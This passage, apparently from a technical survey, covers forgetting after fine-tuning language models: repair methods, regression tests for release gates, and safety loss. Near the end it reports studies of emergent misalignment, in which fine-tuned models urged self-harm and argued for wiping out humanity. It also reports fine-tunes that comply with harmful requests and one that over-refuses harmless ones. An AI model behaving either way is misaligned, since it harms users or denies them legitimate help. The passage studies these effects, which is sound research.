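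Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, attribute many losses to a break in "task alignment", roughly the link between what a model knows and the answer a task calls for. In experiments on an artificial dataset, they found that the first training steps on a new task can break this link. Brief training on a few old examples can undo such a loss, much as in the birthplace test. Freezing the model's lower layers during fine-tuning also substantially improved results in four settings where models learned tasks in sequence.

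*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this link often involves only the first few tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning changes those tokens, the rest of the answer can go wrong even though the model's internal representations are intact.

### Spectral Unforgetting

More recent methods aim to repair a model after fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, edit the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, one matrix at a time:

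1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the change, Δ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write Δ as a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength.
3. Delete every pattern whose strength is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength.
4. Add the remaining patterns, Δ\*, to the original matrix.

The repaired matrix is therefore

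$$W^* = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta^*$$

If the strengths were 9, 4, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the median would be 1, and the edit would keep only the first two patterns. The threshold comes from random matrix theory. Abro and Tahir assume that a few strong patterns carry the new skill, while the many weak ones are random residue from training that disturbs other abilities. In one matrix from a Llama model, the edit kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

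They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every model on nine general benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. On average, the edit regained 80.9% of the lost points and kept 97.3% of the fine-tuned model's score on the new task.

Qwen lost the most when fine-tuned on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column shows a simpler repair, an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights.

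| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | After the edit | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (the new task) | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 47.7% | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

These figures don't show that the fine-tuned model could still do arithmetic, because the repair starts from the original weights. Deleting a pattern from Δ undoes that part of the fine-tuning. Deleting every pattern would give 100% recovery by definition, even if fine-tuning had erased the ability.

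The experiment does show that the Qwen model can have most of both abilities at once. The part of the change that lowered its GSM8K score was largely separable from the part that raised its MedQA score. By contrast, halving the one change in the two-weight model described earlier would have left both the old and the new answers wrong.

The evidence that the damage comes from random residue is weaker. Plain averaging shrinks strong and weak patterns alike, yet it recovered 76.3% of the loss, nearly as much as the edit. The edit had a clearer advantage in keeping the unplanned improvements on other benchmarks, retaining 73.1% of them against 55.8% for averaging. The average recovery is also sensitive to noise because most of the 30 losses were under 10 points. For a loss of 3 points, a random shift of 1 point changes the recovery figure by 33 percentage points.

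Some of those unplanned improvements suggest that abilities can also be inaccessible before fine-tuning. Qwen's score on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts what happens next in everyday scenes, rose from 50.6% to 87.8% after training on MedQA. Practice with multiple-choice questions probably taught it to give its answers in a usable form, since medical questions are very unlikely to have taught it how everyday scenes continue.

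### HyperRepair

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that uses the model's internal states to compute a correction, which it adds just before the model calculates next-token probabilities. A gate sets the strength of the correction between 0 and 1 based on the prompt. Ideally, the strength is close to 1 for general questions and 0 for questions about the new task.

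Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so a second network, the hypernetwork, learns to produce them:

1. The researchers fine-tune nine copies of one original model on different tasks and train a side network for each, using general questions with correct answers.
2. For each copy, they run 150 general prompts and record how its internal states differ, on average, from those of the original model. They call this record a fingerprint.
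3. The hypernetwork learns to turn a fingerprint into the weights of a suitable side network.
4. For a new fine-tuned model, they compute the fingerprint, and the hypernetwork produces the side network in a single pass.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on three tasks that the hypernetwork had not been trained on. Across 15 general benchmarks, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score, and they kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on the new tasks. Before the repair, the fine-tuned models already scored about 82% of the original average on the general benchmarks, so the repair recovered about 62% of the loss, as calculated from the published scores.

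Some of that 62% is probably new learning, because the side networks trained on labelled questions from the same benchmarks, or from a similar source for HumanEval. Qwen's HellaSwag score fell from 78.8% to 76.1% after fine-tuning on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, and the repair raised it to 87.6%. When the researchers gave all three Qwen models the same side network, without using their fingerprints, the average general score was only 2.24 points lower than with tailored repairs. About 70% of the improvement therefore did not require tailoring the repair to what each model had lost.

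The Llama results also show that a failed recovery doesn't prove an ability was erased. Fine-tuning on contract classification cut Llama's MMLU score from 64.0% to 28.1%, and the repair raised it only to 28.4%, not far above guessing. The knowledge was still stored in the model, though, because Tang, Wang and colleagues had used LoRA, and switching off the weights it added would bring the score back to 64.0%.

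### SFT-as-context

Tang, Hua and colleagues, who measured the average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities, use the original model to repair the fine-tuned model's answers. The fine-tuned model first answers the user's question. A program then gives the original model the question and that answer, with fixed instructions to keep the answer unless it finds a concrete error or a broken requirement. The user sees only the original model's output.

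| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (new skill, competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| CoQA (conversational questions), programming models | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

Across all 19 pairs of models, the method recovered 94.2% of the loss in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. The average loss across 11 measures was 33.2 points, or 23.7 without two measures from the nutrition models that each fell by more than 75 points. Another measure, which fell by 40 points, checks only whether a reply to a mathematics question introduces its result with the word for "answer" in the right language.

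The recovery is again little evidence of what the fine-tuned model retained, because a different model writes the final answer. In a more direct test, a control experiment, the researchers gave the fine-tuned nutrition models their own answers and the same instructions, and only 1.3% of replies were in the user's language. The instructions and a second attempt did not restore the ability, though another prompt might have.

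SFT-as-context can work better as a repair than sending each question to whichever model suits it. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the original models got both the answer and the format right 21.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 15.1%. Choosing the better of the two replies for every question would have given 27.2%. SFT-as-context reached 30.7% because it can combine one model's solution with the other's formatting.

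The original model can also copy faults it would otherwise avoid. Tang, Hua and colleagues showed original models answers from versions altered not to refuse harmful requests. The original models complied with 17.4% of harmful requests on their own and 62.3% after seeing the altered models' answers.

### Repairing a candidate before release

A regression gate should count a recoverable loss in full, because users are affected by what the model actually does. If a customer writes to the furniture retailer in French and gets a reply in English, it doesn't help them that the model could have replied in French to a different prompt. Recoverability does affect how hard the loss is to fix, since a repair may take less work than another round of training.

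| Method | What the developer needs | Work before release | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Unforgetting | Original and fine-tuned weights | Up to 3 minutes on one GPU for models with 3 to 4 billion weights | None |
| HyperRepair | Both models and a hypernetwork trained for the same original model | Under a minute on one GPU, once the hypernetwork exists | A side network about 0.13% of the model's size |
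| SFT-as-context | Both models, with no access to their weights | Writing the instructions | A second model reads the first answer and writes another |

HyperRepair's one-minute figure excludes most of the work. Someone must first fine-tune nine models, train a side network for each one for 1,500 steps, and train the hypernetwork for another 3,000 steps. This preparation could make sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model for many clients, but not for a retailer with a single candidate model.

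The extra computation SFT-as-context requires depends on how long the answers are. For mathematics and programming, the second answer added at most 13% to the number of tokens generated, but only because the fine-tuned models wrote so much. On IFEval, the mathematics models averaged 7,469 tokens and the original models then added 972. For English nutrition questions, the first answer was 415 tokens and the second 823, so the total roughly tripled. Customer-service replies are also short, so the retailer could see a similarly large increase, and it would have to keep two models running.

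The retailer has both sets of weights, so it could try averaging them or applying the spectral edit in an afternoon. Either would produce a new candidate, which has to go through the whole gate. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, fine-tuning had left 41 benchmark scores roughly unchanged, but after the edit six of those were at least 3 points below the original model's. The retailer would also need its supervisors to grade new draft replies, because a repair that restores the IFEval score could undo some of the rise from 61% to 83% in the share of replies they accept. If it does, retraining at a lower learning rate is the next thing to try.

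## Before-and-after comparisons of published models

The retailer can judge a candidate better if it knows how much earlier ability fine-tuned models usually lose. Researchers can estimate this by comparing published fine-tuned models with the models they started from. The researchers don't control the training, but they test models that developers actually release.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 before-and-after pairs of open models. They report using 12 benchmarks in the main text but list 18 in the appendix, divided into nearly 100 smaller tests. They ran each test at least three times and counted lost questions (right before, wrong after) separately from gained ones (wrong before, right after). Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which is Qwen2.5 trained further on program code, lost 7.6% of the questions and gained 6.2%. Comparing total scores would have shown only the net loss of 1.4 percentage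 points.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some lost items are questions that the original model never knew and happened to guess correctly. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If a model's accuracy is a, lucky guesses therefore make up this share of all its answers:

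$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

To lose an item by chance, the model has to guess it correctly before training and get it wrong afterwards. If these two events are independent, the expected share of such items is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Corrected forgetting is the share of items lost minus the share expected to be lost by chance, with a minimum of zero. The share expected to be gained by chance is the same, so the correction normally doesn't alter the net change.

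Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Lucky guesses made up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the original answers. Multiplying this by the 30% of answers that are wrong after training gives 2%, and subtracting that from the 10-point drop gives a corrected forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues put it at "about 6%" in both the first version of their paper and the final version, published at ICLR 2026. The formula is the same in both versions, so the mistake may be limited to this example.

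On 1,000 MMLU questions, the retailer's candidate model went from right to wrong on 60 and from wrong to right on 40, so its accuracy fell from 72% to 70%. By the formula, 28 of the changes in each direction are due to chance, which leaves 32 losses and 12 gains.

This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that questions the reference model guessed correctly are no more likely than others to be answered wrongly later. But fine-tuning on refund requests probably doesn't teach the model those answers, and a fresh guess would be wrong 75% of the time. If the model guesses afresh on all of these questions, chance alone would produce 70 lost items, more than the retailer found. The true number depends on how often the model repeats its earlier guess, which can't be determined from the accuracy figures. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only the items on which pairs of runs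 agreed, and found similar trends.

### Losses by kind of training

The table gives corrected losses and gains for some of the smaller models, as percentages of all questions. A base model has learned only to predict text, and instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests.

| Model | Further training | Lost | Gained | Lost in "culture" | Lost in "knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Large amounts of code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
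| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Large amounts of mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Reasoning, from a base model | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 |
| s1.1 7B | A little reasoning data, from an instruction-tuned model | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 5.7 |
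| OpenThinker3 7B | Much reasoning data on mixed subjects | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| Nemotron code reasoning 7B | Much reasoning data on code | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Many mathematics solutions | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 33.8 |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one above 20% high. Most of the models had low or moderate losses, and larger models usually lost less. Qwen2.5-Instruct lost 8.5% of the questions with 3 billion parameters and 6.7% with 32 billion. Among reasoning models, those trained on narrow data lost the most.

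The labels "culture" and "knowledge" are broader than the tests behind them, though both categories look like weak spots. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting the objects in a list. The researchers also grouped tests with similar patterns of loss and gain, so the differences between categories partly reflect this grouping.

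The gains also need careful interpretation. Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B gained 19% of the questions in the main mathematics category, which includes parts of MMLU. On MMLU, Harmon and colleagues showed base models worked examples without reasoning but told instruction-tuned models to think step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. They also think that many gains reflect easier access to knowledge the base model already had.

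They also tried averaging the weights from before and after training, one of the repairs described earlier. This helped slightly with the first OpenThinker 7B, where the change in the weights was 1.8% as large as the original weights. With OpenThinker3, where the change was about 20% as large, the averaged model often repeated words without reaching an answer. The retailer can calculate this ratio before trying averaging.

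### Answers in the wrong format

Some of the apparent forgetting came from replies the grading program couldn't parse, such as the answers inside code mentioned earlier. When the answer options were numbers, a Nemotron code model would reply with the number instead of its letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which lost 21.4% of the questions, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

To separate such cases from wrong answers, Harmon and colleagues extracted answers with another language model instead of fixed text-matching rules. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct then stood out less, but the overall trends stayed the same. The extracting model was given the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to find that answer in an ambiguous reply. Losses remained even so, which suggests that format explains only part of them.

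A gate should count format failures in full, like any other recoverable loss, even though a clearer prompt or a program that accepts more output formats may be enough to fix them.

### Version updates, question by question

Developers also replace models with newer versions, which can involve new pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Studies of these updates can't isolate the forgetting caused by fine-tuning, but they can measure how many changes don't show up in a net score.

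In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had two pairs of models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. He borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it helps show whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, he divided the change in the share of correct answers by that change's estimated error. A change counted as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

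| Update | Change in accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

In total, 21.3% of the questions changed reliably for Llama 3.1 and 28.0% for Qwen3. The Llama figure is uncertain because it corresponds to 426 questions, while other results in the same paper add up to 591, or 29.6%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, although both improved overall.

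The threshold for a "reliable" change is also low for some questions. Cacioli used one error estimate for all questions in a pair, and under that estimate a difference of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten runs each will differ by at least two about half the time by chance. But most of the changes were much larger. The median shift among questions that changed was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

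In another check, Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels and found that Qwen's number of losses was within the range the swaps produced. Each swap seems to have moved all ten results for a question together, which reverses the direction of a change without altering its size. If so, the check tests whether gains outnumber losses and can't show that the losses are noise.

Most developers run each question once. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the ten-run results with single runs that always chose the most probable token. The single runs missed 42% of the questions that had changed reliably, and 25% of the questions they flagged as changed had not changed reliably.

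Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three commercial OpenAI models using 50 runs per question. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the results between versions, this procedure found no changed questions.

| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
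|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A gate based on total scores would have passed the first update on all three tests, even though the new model had become reliably worse on some questions in each.

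The drop on IFBench in the second update came almost entirely from formatting. The score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by 0.04 under looser grading, which forgives small differences in presentation. Whether this update counts as a regression therefore depends on how much formatting variation the customer's software can accept.

These shares would probably be lower on easier tests. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 trial questions were of this kind, so a gate based on that benchmark would have been unlikely to detect changes in these models.

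Across all their comparisons, including a direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu used the 50 runs to find 202 cases in which the new model did reliably worse on a question. Comparing one randomly chosen run from each model identified only 87 of these as lost items. That method produced 175 lost items in all, so about half were not reliable losses, and on 8 of them the new model was reliably better.

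### Predicting which answers will be lost

If a developer could predict the lost items, it could send those questions to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to predict them, mainly using five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

On MMLU-Pro, the new models failed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly, although accuracy rose in four of the five updates. The percentages would be smaller as shares of the whole test. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old ones scored between 28% and 42%. Each question has ten options, so if the old models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, roughly 16% to 29% of their correct answers were lucky, which could account for many of the losses.

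Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs. For multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence worked best. For programming and harder mathematics, adding a measure, such as KL divergence, of how differently the two models rated the same reply often helped. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

The predictions were also less useful in practice than they first appeared, because their accuracy depended on already knowing which questions the old model got right. With that knowledge, using the new model's confidence to pick the lost item from a pair of MMLU-Pro items, one lost and one kept, worked 82% to 85% of the time. Without it, the figure was 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for chance.

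Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model in three cases. They chose the warning signs of risk after seeing the results. Only one case produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three more correct programs out of 164.

### New faults in generated code

A model can solve more problems than its predecessor and still fail in worse ways. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares the Python programs two models write. It tests whether the programs work, how fast they run, and whether they contain faults such as syntax errors or duplicated code. The researchers chose modified versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder from a public repository, favouring those with the most downloads.

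| Model and change | Test | Change in tasks solved (points) | Extra syntax errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | +2.0 | 12.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | +3.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | +14.9 | 1.0 |
| | BigCodeBench | +9.3 | 3.4 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | −18.7 | 9.0 |
| | BigCodeBench | +6.7 | 30.8 |

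The grammar of Kotlin, another programming language, may have interfered with the Python the models wrote. Both fine-tuned models would still have passed a gate based on the number of tasks solved. In the last row, the merged model solved more tasks while making many more syntax errors, which is possible if most of the errors were in programs that would have failed anyway.

Merging sometimes improved performance. A version of DeepSeek-Coder merged with two other coding models scored 26 percentage points higher on HumanEval+. Such faults also occur in proprietary models. On BigCodeBench, Abbassi and colleagues found that GPT-4o left out 52 more imports or declarations per 100 tasks than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and its solve rate was 12 percentage points lower.

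### Why published models often seem to forget less

Most of the models Harmon and colleagues tested lost less than 13% of the questions, whereas controlled experiments with SFT have often lowered scores by 30 points. Developers preparing a model for publication can mix general data into the training, try several learning rates and discard bad runs, while researchers studying forgetting often choose conditions that cause it. The lower losses of the OpenThinker models are consistent with the benefit of mixed data, but nobody has counted the discarded runs, so the effect of discarding them is unknown.

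The choice of tests also affects how much loss is measured. Many of the comparisons in Harmon and colleagues start from a base model, which has few chat skills to lose, and most of their questions are multiple-choice. Tang, Hua and colleagues found much larger losses in popular published models, partly because they tested following instructions and replying in the user's language. A model's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it has kept its general abilities.

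Comparisons of published models can't establish what caused a loss, because the models differ in many ways. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which had RL, lost 21.4% of the questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, which had SFT on another model's reasoning, lost 8.7%. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Most controlled experiments found the reverse, but these two models also had different training data, and Harmon and colleagues limited the RL model to 4,096 tokens per answer and the SFT model to 32,768.

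For the same reason, their finding that SFT and RL cause similar forgetting in published reasoning models doesn't contradict the controlled comparisons, which held the starting model and the prompts fixed. In the published models, narrower data or longer training could cancel any advantage of RL.

The retailer can still use the published figures to recognise an unusual result. A candidate that lost 25% of the questions after the correction for guessing would be closer to OpenMath2 than to most released models. To find out why, the retailer would have to retrain the model with one thing changed, such as the learning rate or the share of general data.

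## Tests of abilities that general benchmarks leave out

When Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval. A gate with only those two benchmarks would have passed the model. But its performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4% relative to its original score. A retailer with French and German customers would want to know this before releasing the model.

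### What CapTrack measures

CapTrack, the test suite that exposed this loss, adapts 28 public benchmarks and sorts their measures into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with a suitable prompt | Knowledge, reasoning, other languages, reworded questions |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Refusals, answer length, how much of the expected content an answer includes |
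| HOW | How the model carries out instructions | Output format, tool use, keeping to earlier instructions, citing sources |

Some of the adaptations are simple. To see how a model handles an incomplete request, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens off a long prompt, which removes the question. They test output formatting by asking for answers to GSM8K problems in JSON.

They tested seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 pairs of answers, or SFT followed by DPO, once with legal data and once with medical data. Half of the SFT examples were general instructions. The SFT learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, the low rate at which Lin and colleagues found much less forgetting, so an unusually high learning rate can't explain the losses.

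The table shows average changes after SFT on the legal data, as percentages of the original scores.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Expected content included in answers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Answer length | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The Llama models' performance in other languages fell by 29.4%. Llama and Gemma also got 16.6% and 10.2% worse, respectively, at keeping to earlier instructions when a user asked a follow-up question. All three families' citation scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2%. The models still cited sources in the right format, but the sources supported their answers less often. For example, a retailer's model could cite the wrong clause of a warranty in the correct format.

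Larger models forgot consistently less only on citations. The median absolute correlation between changes in two abilities was 0.21, so a stable score on one test is weak evidence that the others are stable. Averaging all the tests can hide forgetting, because some models with almost no average change had large losses in one group of tests.

### Real harm and wanted changes

The retailer may want some of the changes in the table, such as shorter replies without emojis, and Thede and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer. Reading the measures together can help. Gemma's answers became 39.3% shorter and included 18.5% less of the expected content, so the model had cut more than padding. Qwen's became slightly shorter with almost no loss of content, which many developers would accept.

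Changes in refusals are harder to interpret. Gemma's score on the prompts with the question cut off, which counts attempts to respond, fell by 54.9% because the fine-tuned models declined to answer much more often. But the best reply to such a prompt may be to point out that the question is missing, and the result depends on whether the judge treats that reply as a refusal. By contrast, Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% after DPO, a change few developers would want.

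A developer can settle many of these cases by listing the intended changes before training. If the retailer asks for shorter replies, its gate should ignore length and test whether the replies still contain the delivery date, price and refund conditions.

### DPO, LoRA and merging under a wider test

Thede and colleagues used different data and learning rates for SFT and DPO in their main experiments, so they also ran a comparison that matched the amount of data, subject mix, learning rate and batch size. In that comparison, the average loss was 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with SFT.

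The models don't seem to have forgotten less under DPO simply because they learned less. In the main experiments, scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose by an average of 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after SFT, calculated from the published results. On a test of cause and effect in medical texts, however, SFT helped all seven models more than DPO did. Shenfeld and colleagues found about as much forgetting with SimPO as with SFT, perhaps because SimPO lacks DPO's frozen reference model.

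Following SFT with DPO recovered some of the performance lost with SFT alone. Llama's drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its answers included 4.8% more of the expected content than before any fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may reflect padding or rigid response patterns instead of a restored ability.

LoRA and merging both reduced forgetting, but they also weakened the new legal skill. Raising LoRA's rank or learning rate improved the model's performance on legal tasks but made it forget more. Four ways of merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones had the same trade-off, and none of the four protected the most vulnerable abilities without reducing legal performance.

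Changing the data didn't reliably help either. Fine-tuning on general instructions instead of legal ones reduced some losses of ability and increased others, and so did removing the general half of the legal mixture. Bethune and colleagues found that replay helped, but they replayed text from the models' own pretraining, while CapTrack's general examples came from public instruction datasets.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

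None of the retailer's three benchmarks includes a request that the model should refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on why this matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Popular harmless instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the tested models' safety, though less severely. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training to be helpful might conflict with refusing. *DataShield* (2026) supports the second explanation, finding that harmless fine-tuning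 leaves a model's ability to recognize harm intact but makes it more willing to comply in general.

Safety training may also be easier to lose than other skills. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a general task in both orders. When they trained it on BBQ, a test of social bias, and then on school science questions, accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 points. In the opposite order, accuracy on the science questions fell by 1 point. The safety task lost more in all nine pairs they tried, sometimes by only about a point. The safety tasks that were forgotten most had also ended training in narrower minima of the loss function, as the curvature theory would predict.

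On a test of recognising toxic statements about 13 groups of people, the model's performance fell most on statements about Muslims, whichever general task it learned second. In the worst case, the drop for that group was 10 points larger than the average. The safety tasks were mostly short question-and-answer exercises learned in 100 training steps, so losses in a commercial model's safety training may differ in size.

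Safety scores can also vary between models trained in the same way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca or Dolly, with no safety questions in the training data. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. With the same data and settings, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. If a gate had allowed at most 80% compliance, the seed alone would have determined whether the model passed.

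When Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from text close to their own output. It is unclear whether the study's starting models were instruction-tuned. Fraser and colleagues say they were, but link to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had much less safety training to lose.

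Results for public fine-tunes are more mixed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 12 published small models with the official chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They used 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. The table shows average losses in points, so negative numbers are improvements. The middle column excludes one of the Llama models because it is the original model before instruction tuning.

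| | Llama, all 8 | Llama, 7 fine-tunes | Qwen, 4 fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | −2.6 | −2.4 | 20.1 |
| General ability | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

Most of the Llama models' average loss on cyberattacks came from the one model without instruction tuning. The other models still include some that people had deliberately made unsafe, and Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so these averages don't describe public fine-tunes in general. The Qwen results show why a gate should test responses to both harmful and harmless requests. One Qwen model became 18.5 points better at refusing harmful requests but 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless ones. It might have refused to tell a customer how to remove a stain with bleach.

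### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

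*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two controls in the study did not produce the effect. One trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code presented as teaching material. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The implied intentions behind the code seem to matter, although researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a check that the reply is outside the subject of the training data. Without this check, a model trained on risky financial advice could fail the quick-buck question by giving the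 kind of advice it was trained on.

The rate of misaligned replies after fine-tuning varies widely. In Craig Dickson's study of nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.68%, and asking for replies in a structured format doubled that rate. Training on harmful advice has a stronger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports, with eight replies to each of 168 unrelated prompts. These figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the datasets. The choice of questions matters because some produce misaligned replies more often than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found this variation and could partly use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to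 predict which questions would produce bad replies.

Capability benchmarks alone can't show whether fine-tuning has made a model behave badly, because a model can keep its knowledge and give worse advice, or lose knowledge and give bad advice by mistake. Filtering replies by coherence score removes nonsense but not a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Domingues and colleagues therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It has 3,202 test items and excludes any on the same subject as the fine-tuning data.

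They applied it to eight open models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The control models showed almost no emergent misalignment, which is evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles across the eight behaviours, so a gate with one misalignment score would not have distinguished them.

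### An instrument for changed dispositions

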